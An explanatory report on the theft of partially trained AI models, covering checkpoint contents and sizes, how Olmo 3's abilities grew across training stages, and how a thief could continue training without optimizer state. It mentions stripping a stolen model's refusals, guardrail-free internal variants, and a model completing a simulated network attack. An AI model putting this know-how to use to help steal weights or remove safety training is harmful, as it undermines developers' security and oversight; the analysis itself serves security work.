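# Theft of partially trained AI models and training checkpoints

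## What a training run saves, and why

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, among the most capable of its time, which a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains for weeks or months on large clusters of specialised chips. During training, the cluster repeatedly saves the unfinished model to disk. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the model's weights at that moment and often the extra data needed to resume training from that point. Theft of the finished model is the more familiar worry, but a thief who copies the checkpoint files halfway through training gets a model that already works to some degree and that further training could improve.

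The value of a stolen checkpoint depends on how far training had progressed and whether the thief can continue it without the developer's data and methods. Checkpoints are harder to protect when there are more of them. A checkpoint's contents affect both its value and how hard it is to protect.

### Weights, and how training changes them

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a calculation with a fixed structure, and weights (or parameters), which are a huge collection of adjustable numbers. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the predictions. The model's abilities after training are stored in its weights, so a copy of the weights is for most purposes a copy of the model. Some developers release open-weight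 models, whose weights anyone can download.

Training repeats one operation, the step, many times. In each step, the program runs the model on a batch of text and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and 0.2 gives 1.61. The program then calculates the gradient, which measures how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would change the loss. It adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate.

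After any training step, the weights form a complete model that can be run, so a thief can steal a working model before training ends. It is usually worse than the model the same run will produce a month later.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, teaches the model to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types in but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data such as mathematics and code. Post-training then makes the model usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program or a person scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. All three stages adjust the weights by the same kind of step and produce similar-looking files, but they use different data and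 scoring. Developers can also take an existing model, their own or another company's, and pretrain it further on different data, which is called continued pretraining.

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The recipe is the full set of settings and methods: the architecture, the later stages of training, the plan for the learning rate, and the data mix (which texts the model trains on, in what proportions and in what order).

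### What a full checkpoint holds

Running a model takes only its weights, but resuming a run takes more, and the reason lies in the rule for updating the weights. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, a study of training runs that stop and start again, writes a common form of it like this:

new average = μ × old average + gradient

new weight = old weight − learning rate × new average

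The number μ is a fraction below one, often 0.9. The average (strictly a fading sum) smooths out differences between batches, so a weight follows the trend of its recent gradients and a single odd batch cannot move it far. Most large language models are trained with Adam, which also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, which shrinks the steps for weights with large, erratic gradients. These averages make up the optimizer state.

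Mitra points out that the next step depends only on the current weights, the averages, the learning rate and the next batch. A pause changes none of these if the checkpoint preserves them. The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, follows a schedule and usually shrinks towards the end of the run, so the checkpoint has to record the position in that schedule. The batch depends on how far the program had read into the data and on the random seeds that set the shuffling, so the checkpoint has to record those as well.

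Tests on small models support this argument. When Mitra interrupted the training of a small GPT-2-style language model and restored the full state each time, the result matched the uninterrupted run exactly. An image classifier reached 87.34% accuracy with interruptions and 88.07% without, a gap Mitra attributes to the program drawing the images in a new order after each pause. In *SOLAR* (2026), which presents a method of adjusting the learning rate during pretraining, researchers deliberately broke a run by multiplying its learning rate by eight, then returned to a checkpoint that held every item named above. The repeated stretch drew the same samples as an undisturbed reference run and matched it to within 3 parts in 10 million. The models in that work had at most a billion parameters. Bit-for-bit replay is harder on a cluster of thousands of chips, where the order in which the machines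 add numbers can vary, but the update rule is the same at any size.

Practical lists of what to save are slightly longer than the theory requires. *CropCop* (2026), which describes training a plant-disease classifier on a service that cuts sessions off, adds the scaling factor for low-precision arithmetic, a smoothed copy of the weights and a fingerprint of the configuration. The aim was to keep an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment".

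### The size of the files

The largest model in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters, or weights. Storing each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes) is enough to run the model, so the weights take up 810 GB.

Training needs more precise numbers than the 16-bit format provides. In that format, a weight just above 1 can change only in steps of about 0.001, so an update of 0.0001 would be lost to rounding. Training programs therefore keep a 32-bit version of each weight, and Adam's two averages take 32 bits each.

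| Part of the checkpoint | Size at 405 billion parameters | Needed to run the model? | Needed to resume exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.62 TB at 32 bits (810 GB at 16 bits) | Yes, 16 bits will do | Yes, at full precision |
| Optimizer state (two averages per weight) | 3.24 TB | No | Yes |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | Negligible | No | Yes |
| Position in the data | Negligible | No | Yes |
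| Random seeds and generator states | Negligible | No | Yes |

The total is 4.86 TB, six times the size of the file used to run the model. *FastPersist* (2024), which describes a faster way to write checkpoints, counts 14 bytes per parameter instead of the 12 in this sum, because it adds a 16-bit copy of the weights to the 12 bytes stored when training with Adam. That would bring the total to 5.67 TB. Either way, most of the checkpoint is optimizer state, which *DataStates-LLM* (2026), another paper on checkpoint writing, treats as necessary for a proper restart.

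These sums apply only when the run trains every weight, and not all runs do. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a model to about 119 billion parameters on a single machine with eight chips. At the largest size, the run kept the main body of the model fixed in compressed form and trained small add-on matrices with 2.26 billion parameters, which made the corresponding optimizer state about 45 times smaller. A checkpoint from such a run is hardly bigger than the model.

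### Four reasons for saving

The most frequent saves are for recovering from failures. Hardware will fail during a long run on a big cluster, and the developer then loses all progress since the last checkpoint. On the cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the system typically saves weights and optimizer state every five minutes, so a crash loses at most five minutes of progress. Each save takes seconds and runs in the background. Developers also use checkpoints to recover when a run goes wrong without a hardware fault, such as when the loss suddenly shoots up. For that purpose, the *SOLAR* experiments kept two rolling checkpoints, refreshed every 1,000 updates, which added 0.59% to the running time for the largest model. Recovery checkpoints have to hold the full training state, and they are short-lived when newer ones overwrite them.

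Developers also use checkpoints to test whether the model is improving during the run. This testing needs only the weights. Shravan did it by measuring loss on held-out text, which the model never trained on, separately for subjects such as code and Indian languages at each stage of growth.

Checkpoints also carry a model from one stage to the next. The base model at the end of pretraining is the starting point for mid-training, and the output of mid-training goes into post-training. In between, the company holds a powerful model that nobody outside can use. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) relayed that an unreleased OpenAI model codenamed "Spud" had finished pretraining. A small model's checkpoint may also matter to somebody who wants a large model, because the large one can be built from it. Shravan started from a dense network of 1.78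 billion parameters and grew it in stages, building each larger model from the smaller one's trained weights. He also cites Qwen1.5-MoE, whose developers expanded a model of 1.8 billion parameters and reached the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model at roughly a quarter of the training cost.

Lastly, developers keep research snapshots, which are checkpoints saved for study or comparison, including those from experimental, failed and shelved runs. Failed runs can be worth keeping because the failure may not be obvious. Shravan describes several faults that broke something the run relied on while the checkpoint and loss still looked plausible. Earlier copies help to find where that happened. Research also produces variants that no customer ever sees. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, researchers who test models often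 work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the public release. Each of the four purposes leaves its own copies, often in different places and for different lengths of time.

### What a thief gets at once, and what he might get later

A thief who has the weights can run the model if he also has the architecture, the tokenizer (the table used to split text into tokens) and enough chips to hold 810 GB. He doesn't need the other four terabytes. Running the model costs him very little compared with what the developer spent on training it. The developer can't monitor how he uses it, and he can train away any refusals of dangerous requests it has learned. The model's quality depends on when the checkpoint was saved. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining continues text, though more clumsily than the final base model would, and has had no safety training to remove. One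 from the last weeks of post-training is close to the finished product.

To get the finished model, a thief who steals a partially trained one has to pay for the remaining compute, find suitable data and work out a recipe for the later stages. If the run had used 60% of its pretraining compute when he copied the model, he still has to supply the other 40%, plus the compute for mid-training and post-training.

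The rest of the full checkpoint helps a thief continue training less than its size would suggest. The saved position in the data and the random seeds, which reproduce the shuffled order of the text, are of little use without the text itself, which he does not have. The running averages and the position in the schedule are more useful because they let him take the next step at about the right size, although in Mitra's small language-model test the runs that lost their averages ended only slightly worse. Exact replay is mainly useful to the developer, for instance to tell a bug from bad luck, and a thief would be content with a different model that is just as good.

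### The public record

No frontier developer is publicly known to have had a mid-training checkpoint stolen. Three general searches on 4 December 2026, two of news and one of the web, found no confirmed case. They did not cover the last days of November or prosecutions of insiders, so they could have missed one.

The nearest thing to a theft of a partially trained model is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. In a notice of 9 November, quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), it said the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) gives the last item as "incomplete model weights".

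"Incomplete" could describe models still in training or sets of files with parts missing. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the notice, takes it the first way, using a word that means "unfinished". If files were missing, the intruder had fragments that would not run. None of these accounts identifies the customers whose weights were involved or the size of the models, and the word "reached" does not establish that the weights were copied. Weights do not seem to have been the target. Fireworks attributes the October credential breach to a financially motivated group, and *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the trade involved, in which criminals hijack a company's access to language models and resell it.

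Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 exposed unreleased work but, as far as anyone has reported, not model weights. In March a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about a model named Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder. In April members of a private online forum used a contractor's access to get into the preview version of that model. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes people using the model, which is very different from having a copy. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment.

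The Fireworks case also suggests that finding no evidence of access is weak evidence that none occurred. In its first notice, in October, the company reported no evidence of access to customers' models. The incomplete weights came to light a month later, after an outside security firm had examined the systems.

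## How Olmo 3's abilities grew during training

Frontier developers do not publish their unfinished models, so outsiders cannot measure what a copy taken halfway through a training run could do. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes its Olmo 3 models with their training data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training, so anyone can test a model as it stood partway through. Olmo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model and somewhat weaker than the best open-weight models of its own size, but the order in which its abilities appeared is a reasonable first guess at the order in larger models.

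### The stages and the saved copies

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, through the same sequence of stages. Pretraining uses 5.93 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 5.5 trillion for the larger. About three quarters of the text comes from web pages, and most of the rest is academic papers and code. Mid-training adds only 100 billion tokens, with a much higher share of mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. The long-context extension, a third stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, teaches the model to handle 65,536 tokens at once instead of 8,192 and completes the base model. Post-training then consists of supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL, mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

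Pretraining accounts for most of the cost. Training the 32B model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took about 44 of those days, the first nine and a half on half the chips. Mid-training took one and a half days, the long-context stage one day, and post-training nine days.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) names each released checkpoint by its stage and step number, according to its *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested about 40 checkpoints of the 7B base model. Their checkpoints run to step 1,413,814 in stage 1, step 47,600 in stage 2 and step 11,921 in stage 3. Each pretraining step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so the earliest trained checkpoint in the set, from step 1,000, had processed about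 4 billion tokens.

### Grammar comes first

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested each checkpoint's grammar by giving it an opening such as "I love" and comparing the probabilities of a correct ending ("books") and an incorrect one ("book"). Olmo 3's preference for the correct form levelled off somewhere between 10 and 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through pretraining. From then on, it assigned the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one.

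Word meanings took longer to settle. The researchers measured how closely the model's internal representation of a word matched the one in the final checkpoint, and the match levelled off at around 2 trillion tokens, a third of the way through training. This is weaker evidence than the grammar test, because similarity to the final checkpoint has to reach its maximum by the end whatever the model has learned. It shows when the representations stopped changing much, but not how good they were. Pythia, an older family of models with public checkpoints, developed in the same order with far less text. Even the finished Olmo 3 7B base model did badly on puzzles that ask for one word to link three others, such as "chair" for "rocking, wheel, high".

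### Why loss falls quickly and then slowly

Common patterns are easy to learn because they appear in every batch. A model sees the comma and the word "the" millions of times in its first few steps, while a fact about a minor chemical compound may appear a handful of times in the whole run. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints of OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 175 billion parameters. They found that the tokens whose predictions stopped improving after the first 10% of training were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Once a model has learned these easy tokens, further improvement has to come from rarer and harder ones.

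Xia and colleagues also found that perplexity, which is the average loss in another form (*e* raised to the power of the loss), falls roughly as a power law in compute. A simplified version shows what this means for a thief. Suppose that the part of the loss which training can still remove shrinks like this:

removable loss = A × (tokens seen)^(−0.3)

The constant A sets the scale, and 0.3 is an exponent chosen for the example. With this exponent, each doubling of the tokens removes about 19% of the remaining removable loss. The number of tokens doubles more than eight times between step 1,000 of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining and the 25% mark. It doubles only twice more by the end, and those two doublings use three quarters of the compute. At 25% of the run, the removable loss on this curve is 52% above its final value. It is 23% above at 50% and 3% above at 90%.

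Real runs depart from the curve, mainly because the learning rate changes. A high learning rate keeps the weights jumping around, and lowering it lets them settle, which reduces the loss further. Olmo 3 7B's learning rate follows a cosine-shaped schedule that ends at 10% of its peak, which puts it at roughly four fifths of the peak a quarter of the way through, a little under half at the midpoint and about an eighth at 90%. A copy from the first half of the run therefore performs worse than it could given what it has learned, and a short final phase of training at a low learning rate can recover some of the difference.

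Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it produces the full answer about once in a thousand tries. At 0.8 it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 0.95 about 60%. Loss can therefore improve steadily while an ability seems absent for most of the run and then appears. Ettinger and colleagues faced this problem when they chose their training data by experimenting on small models, which often score at chance on mathematics and code. For those models, they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers.

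The results of Xia and colleagues suggest that the loss is still informative on average. Across 74 multiple-choice tasks, a checkpoint's perplexity predicted how well it did when shown a few examples, regardless of model size. A half-trained large model and a fully trained smaller one with the same perplexity behaved similarly.

### A copy at 25%, 50% or 90%

The clearest series of test scores across a single run comes from OLMo 2 7B, a model from the previous generation. *How2Everything* (2026) scored its checkpoints on How2Bench, a test of writing how-to instructions. The score was 0.09 after 1% of pretraining, 4.74 after 10%, 7.10 after 20%, 7.66 after 40%, 8.39 after 60%, 8.84 after 80% and 10.43 at the end. It reached about two thirds of its final value in the first fifth of pretraining. It also rose more in the last fifth than in either of the two before it. A falling learning rate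 could explain that rise, but it might be measurement noise.

A thief who copied that model at 25% of pretraining would have had a fluent model with most of the skill at this task that pretraining would give it. A copy taken at 50% would have been a little better, and one taken at 90% would have been close to the finished base model. But the finished base model wasn't very good at the task either, scoring only 10.43. Mid-training raised the score to 22.29, and post-training raised it to 27.36.

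A thief who waited for a later copy would save money even if the model had become little more capable. By Ai2's figures, pretraining the 32B Olmo 3 cost about $1.95 million in chip time. Finishing pretraining from a copy taken 25% of the way through would cost about $1.5 million, compared with about $1 million from 50% and about $200,000 from 90%. These figures assume that the thief would want to finish pretraining as planned, which the Olmo 3 results give some reason to doubt.

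### What mid-training adds

Ettinger and colleagues publish scores for the base model at the end of each stage. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100. The first column comes from an experiment Ai2 ran during pretraining.

| Test group | One third of pretraining, then mid-training | Full pretraining only | Full pretraining, then mid-training | Long-context extension added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
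| Mathematics | 57.3 | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Code | 31.2 | 19.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.4 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.4 | 71.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Short written answers | 73.1 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |

General knowledge is mostly in place by the end of pretraining, and mid-training adds only a few points. The mathematics score rises from 23.5 to 59.8 during mid-training, which uses less than 2% more tokens. The 32B model's mathematics score starts higher and rises less, from 48.4 to 69.7, and its code score rises from 29.8 to 39.7. K2-V2, an open 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, went from 46.1 to 72.8 in mathematics over the stages after its main pretraining, but those stages used 2.7 trillion tokens.

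The amount of mathematics in the data can't explain a jump that large. The pretraining mix already had 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, while the mid-training mix has about 19 billion tokens of mathematics. The jump seems to come from the kind of text. Ai2 kept structured material, such as question-and-answer pairs, out of pretraining, partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores. Some of the jump is therefore probably the model getting better at using in tests what it had already partly learned. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because Ai2 searched the mid-training data for them and removed what it found.

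The first column is the most useful for judging a stolen checkpoint. Ai2 reports that it tested its mid-training data while the main run was still going, starting from a checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens, about a third of the way through. After both models were trained on the same final mix, the early checkpoint came within 2.5 points of the fully pretrained model on four of the five test groups and did slightly better on the fifth. It also beat the fully pretrained model without mid-training on every group. On these tests, the last two thirds of pretraining added very little.

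A thief might not get the same result, because the early copy was further trained on Ai2's own mid-training mix, the last of five rounds of candidates. A model trained on the first round's mix scored 47.4 in mathematics, against 57.1 for the fifth. The real gap was probably wider, since Ai2 removed leaked test questions only from the later mixes. A mix heavy in questions and answers but without mathematics and code led to a mathematics score of 27.5, barely above the score after pretraining alone. Someone with the checkpoint but not Ai2's mix could score anywhere in that range. The comparison also covers only one run at one small size. A model with 7 billion parameters may be too small to benefit fully from the later trillions of tokens, in which case a larger model would lose more by stopping early.

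The last column shows that a later checkpoint can be worse. The long-context extension lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by 5.4 points and the 32B model's by 8.3. A thief who mainly wanted mathematical ability and had no use for very long documents would do better with the checkpoint from before that stage. Several checkpoints can also be more useful than one. Ai2 ran mid-training twice for the 32B model, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a mathematics score about three points higher than that of the better run.

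### What post-training adds

Base and post-trained models are tested differently, so their scores aren't exactly comparable, but the largest single improvement seems to come from supervised fine-tuning. The 32B base model scores 43.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems. After supervised fine-tuning it scores 95.6, though it is now allowed to generate up to 32,768 tokens. That step took about two days, including evaluation. Much of its data was reasoning generated by other open-weight models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and a thief could use those models to generate similar data.

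The later steps improved the 32B model unevenly. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, it scored 73.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 76.0 after preference tuning and 76.8 after the first RL run. Ai2 then continued the RL run from step 750 to step 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 chips and raised the score to 80.6. These differences are probably real, because repeated evaluations of one model on this test varied by only about half a point. The model improved far more on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following. Its score there fell from 37.0 to 34.4 with preference tuning, then rose to 47.6 with the first RL run and 68.1 with the longer one. Its general knowledge hardly changed at any point.

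A thief who copied the model just after supervised fine-tuning would therefore get most of the final model's mathematical ability but much less of its reliability in following detailed instructions. The copy would also be less cautious, as Ai2's combined safety score was 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 83.6 at the end of the long RL run.

RL is also the stage where Ai2 was least sure of its recipe. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory is less developed and that they had to run many experiments to find settings that suited a given base model. They stopped at step 2,300 for lack of compute, while scores were still rising. Cursor's Composer 2 is better evidence of how much a company can add by running its own RL on someone else's weights.

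### When more pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

So far a later pretraining checkpoint has been at least slightly better than an earlier one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier Ai2 model with about a billion parameters, pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They argue, based on controlled experiments and theory, that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, so fine-tuning does more damage to what the model has learned.

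If the effect were general, a thief would sometimes prefer the earlier copy, and the last part of a run would be worth less to him than its cost suggests. But the OLMo-1B comparison used a very small model trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 850 for Olmo 3 7B and about 170 for the 32B model. Ai2's early-copy experiment showed little sign of the effect, since the fully pretrained 7B model scored slightly higher after mid-training on four of the five test groups. Mid-training changes a model less than instruction tuning does, though, so this is only a partial check. If tokens per parameter is what matters, the problem should be rare in very large models, and nobody has shown it in a frontier run.

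Later work has focused on the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the effect and cites a paper whose title claims that pretraining without learning-rate decay improves supervised fine-tuning. If so, a checkpoint stolen in the first half of a run, before most of the decay, might be easier to adapt than the finished base model even though its loss is higher. But the claim concerns the end of the run, and a developer who accepted it could remove the difference by changing the learning-rate schedule.

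### Two checkpoints of a frontier model

Little public evidence compares successive checkpoints of a frontier model. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

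The April checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten runs. Even one success would have shown that it had the ability, because a model does not get through 32 dependent steps by luck. But ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show how much better the May checkpoint was. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for April's 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for May's 6 in 10, so the two ranges mostly overlap. If the checkpoints had the same ability and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, a gap of three or more successes between them would still occur about 37% of the time. Reliably telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take around 40 runs of each checkpoint.

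A count of completed attacks also treats a run that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 2, so the average number of steps completed would be a better measure of progress between two copies. The count cannot separate the effect of further training from that of a change in test conditions, such as a larger token allowance per run.

If the two rates are accurate, the difference matters less to someone who can try repeatedly. Three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success at 30% per attempt, and a 94% chance at 60%. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so attempts are not independent and the better checkpoint would keep more of its advantage.

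## Experiments on continuing a run without its optimizer state or schedule

Ai2 could improve an early Olmo 3 checkpoint because it had every file from the run. A thief may get only the weights, because a developer needs nothing else to test a model or serve it to users. The thief would then have to continue training without Adam's running averages, without knowing the learning rate the run had reached, and with different data. Researchers have measured how much each of these hurts training, mostly on small models.

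### How quickly the old averages fade

Adam's two averages follow the same rule, which Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, write like this:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new value

Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so the gradient average sets the direction of the step and the squared-gradient average mainly sets its size.

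Each step multiplies what remains of the old average by β, a coefficient slightly below one, so after n steps the old average's share of the total is β to the power n. With β = 0.95, that share is 60% after 10 steps and about 0.6% after 100. The gradient average usually has a coefficient of 0.9, which leaves 0.003% after 100 steps. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining took about 1.4 million steps, so 100 steps is less than 0.01% of a run that long.

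Some runs use a slower average for the squared gradients. With a coefficient of 0.999, the value Topollai and Choromanska analyse, 90% of the old average remains after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. It takes about 4,600 steps to fall below 1%, which is still only a third of one percent of the steps in a run like Olmo 3's.

The risk of restarting without Adam's saved averages comes in the first few steps. The program starts the averages of the gradient and its square at zero and corrects for the empty start, so on the first step the corrected averages are the current gradient and its square. Adam divides the gradient by the square root of its square, which gives plus or minus one, so it moves every weight by the full learning rate in a direction that depends on a single batch. Steps in the middle of a run are much shorter because gradients from different batches partly cancel. For a weight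 whose gradients are mostly noise, a typical step with β = 0.9 is about a quarter of the learning rate. The first steps after a restart are therefore several times too long, unless the learning rate starts near zero and rises gradually, which is called warm-up.

### Runs that lost their optimizer state

*LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for shrinking checkpoints, warns that leaving out the optimizer state can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. The experiments confirm that spikes occur but show that they don't last.

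Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They then continued it on 40 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer public collection, once with the saved optimizer state, which holds running averages of past gradients, and once without. The two runs differed slightly at first but ended with similar losses, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. At their batch size, 40 billion tokens is about 17,700 steps, and with a coefficient of 0.95 the old averages stop mattering long before that. They put the old averages' share after 1,000 steps at less than 0.0044%, which is roughly what a coefficient of 0.99 would leave. At 0.95 the share is too small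 to measure.

Their warm-up probably helped. It lasted 1% of the planned steps, or about 1,300, so the learning rate was still below a tenth of its peak when the optimizer's averages had refilled. In another experiment without warm-up, the loss on held-out text spiked and the first steps were chaotic, but after 50 billion tokens the runs with and without warm-up had nearly the same loss.

The measured damage is larger when a run loses its state more than once. Mitra fine-tuned a small GPT-2-style model on a short text collection and interrupted it repeatedly. The interruptions did no harm when the program restored the full state and its schedule counted only training time. When the program discarded Adam's averages at every pause and warmed up again, final perplexity rose from about 25 in the uninterrupted run by 0.76 with short, frequent interruptions and by 0.32 with long ones. Those increases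 equal about 0.03 and 0.01 in loss. A thief loses the state only once, and a long pretraining run would give the model far more time to recover than Mitra's short fine-tuning runs did.

Some training methods even discard the state on purpose. Topollai and Choromanska periodically reset the averages to zero while pretraining small models. The resets helped substantially when the program stored the averages in 16 bits or fewer, but often helped much less at full precision. In low precision, a small update to an average often rounds back to the old value. They calculate that with 16-bit storage and a coefficient of 0.999, about 95% of the updates to the squared-gradient average change nothing. A thief who copied such averages would have out-of-date numbers, and might do better to restart them from zero.

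The penalty was small in Mitra's test and absent in Ibrahim and colleagues' test. Removing the optimizer state from a checkpoint therefore makes the file much smaller but does very little to stop someone from training the model further. A weights-only copy on an evaluation server deserves nearly the same protection as the full checkpoint on the training cluster.

### Copies that answer alike and train differently

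*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that two sets of weights can give the same answers and still respond differently to further training. It uses the fact that some pairs of matrices in a language model affect its predictions only through their product. Doubling every number in one matrix and halving every number in its partner therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. But Adam's updates depend little on the size of the gradients, so both matrices move by about the same amount as before. Relative to the weights, each step becomes half as large for the doubled matrix and twice as large for the halved one.

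Kim trained a model with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, discarded its optimizer state and trained it for 5,000 more. Before continuing, he rescaled the matrix pairs in some copies, more strongly in deeper layers. The rescaling changed the loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart, but by the end the rescaled copies had a perplexity of 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the others.

Storing a developer's checkpoints in this lopsided form would be a weak defence against a thief, who could find the problem by comparing the sizes of the matrices and correct it without any information from the developer. Kim corrected it by making the paired matrices equal in size at the restart and every 50 steps after it, which brought the final perplexity within 0.02 of the untouched run.

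Kim also rescaled the weights of a model with 31 million parameters without adjusting Adam's averages to match, which raised the final perplexity by 0.056. That figure measures the effect of out-of-date averages after an edit, so it doesn't show what a thief would lose by having no averages. The unedited runs are a closer test. Those that discarded their optimizer state reached a perplexity of 23.27, which was better than the 23.92 of those that kept it. But the runs that kept their state also continued the falling tail of the old learning-rate schedule, while the others started a new schedule that went back up to the peak. The new schedule may explain the whole difference.

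### Choosing a learning rate

A thief who has only the weights has to choose a learning rate, which controls how large the updates are. Most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained used a cosine schedule like Olmo 3's, which ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The rate at any step depends on the total run length the developer chose at the start, so a thief who didn't know that length could not work out the rate exactly, even if he knew how many steps the run had completed.

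A thief wouldn't need to know the original peak learning rate exactly. Ibrahim and colleagues continued their Pile model on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama in separate runs with the original peak, half of it and twice it. The final loss, averaged over the old and new data, was 2.47 for the original and half peaks and 2.49 for the doubled one. A higher peak made the model learn the new data slightly better and forget the old data slightly more.

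On German text, the model that kept the learning rate at its low final value, a tenth of the peak, learned the least of all the versions compared. Models learned the new data best when the researchers raised the rate again and let it fall a second time.

Raising the learning rate again also harms the model, even when the data stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues took the model that had finished its run on the Pile and continued training it on the Pile. The loss on held-out Pile text rose by 0.1 when they raised the rate to its old peak, and the model was slow to recover. The loss rose by 0.2 when they raised the rate to double that peak. With new data from SlimPajama, the corresponding increases were 0.35 and 0.45, so the change of data accounted for more of the increase than the change of rate did.

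An earlier checkpoint can be worth more than the finished base model to someone who plans a lot more training. Its loss is higher, but it can be easier to continue, because raising the learning rate undoes some of what the finished model gained when its rate fell. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had dropped when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on a further 6 trillion tokens. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of its general language ability.

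### A short final phase

Nearly every checkpoint is easy to continue under another kind of schedule, in which the learning rate rises, falls a little and then stays constant for most of the run. The developer lowers it quickly to a small value only at the end. Ibrahim and colleagues call this an infinite schedule, because the constant part can go on for as long as there are data. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, described a similar schedule in 2024 and named it warmup-stable-decay.

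In Ibrahim and colleagues' version, the rate in the final phase follows this formula:

rate = constant rate × (final rate ÷ constant rate)^(fraction of the phase completed)

If the final rate is a tenth of the constant one, the rate is at 32% of its starting value halfway through the phase.

They compared two versions of this schedule with the cosine schedule by training models with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama. The final loss was similar for all three. They then split the 300 billion tokens into three equal parts and trained on them one after another. At the end of each part they had two checkpoints, one that had gone through the final phase and one still at the constant rate. They continued from the second, discarding the optimizer state each time. The loss jumped sharply at each restart but recovered immediately, and the model forgot almost nothing.

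A thief who copied a checkpoint from the constant part could finish the model by running the final phase himself. If he took the copy halfway through pretraining and used a tenth of the full run's compute for the final phase, he would end up with roughly what a developer would get from a complete run of 60% of the length, based on the simplified loss curve used earlier for Olmo 3. The part of the loss that more training could remove would be about 17% higher than after the full run. At Ai2's prices for the 32B model, the final phase would cost about $195,000, compared with about $975,000 to complete the second half of pretraining. He would have to find data either way, but only a fifth as much for the final phase.

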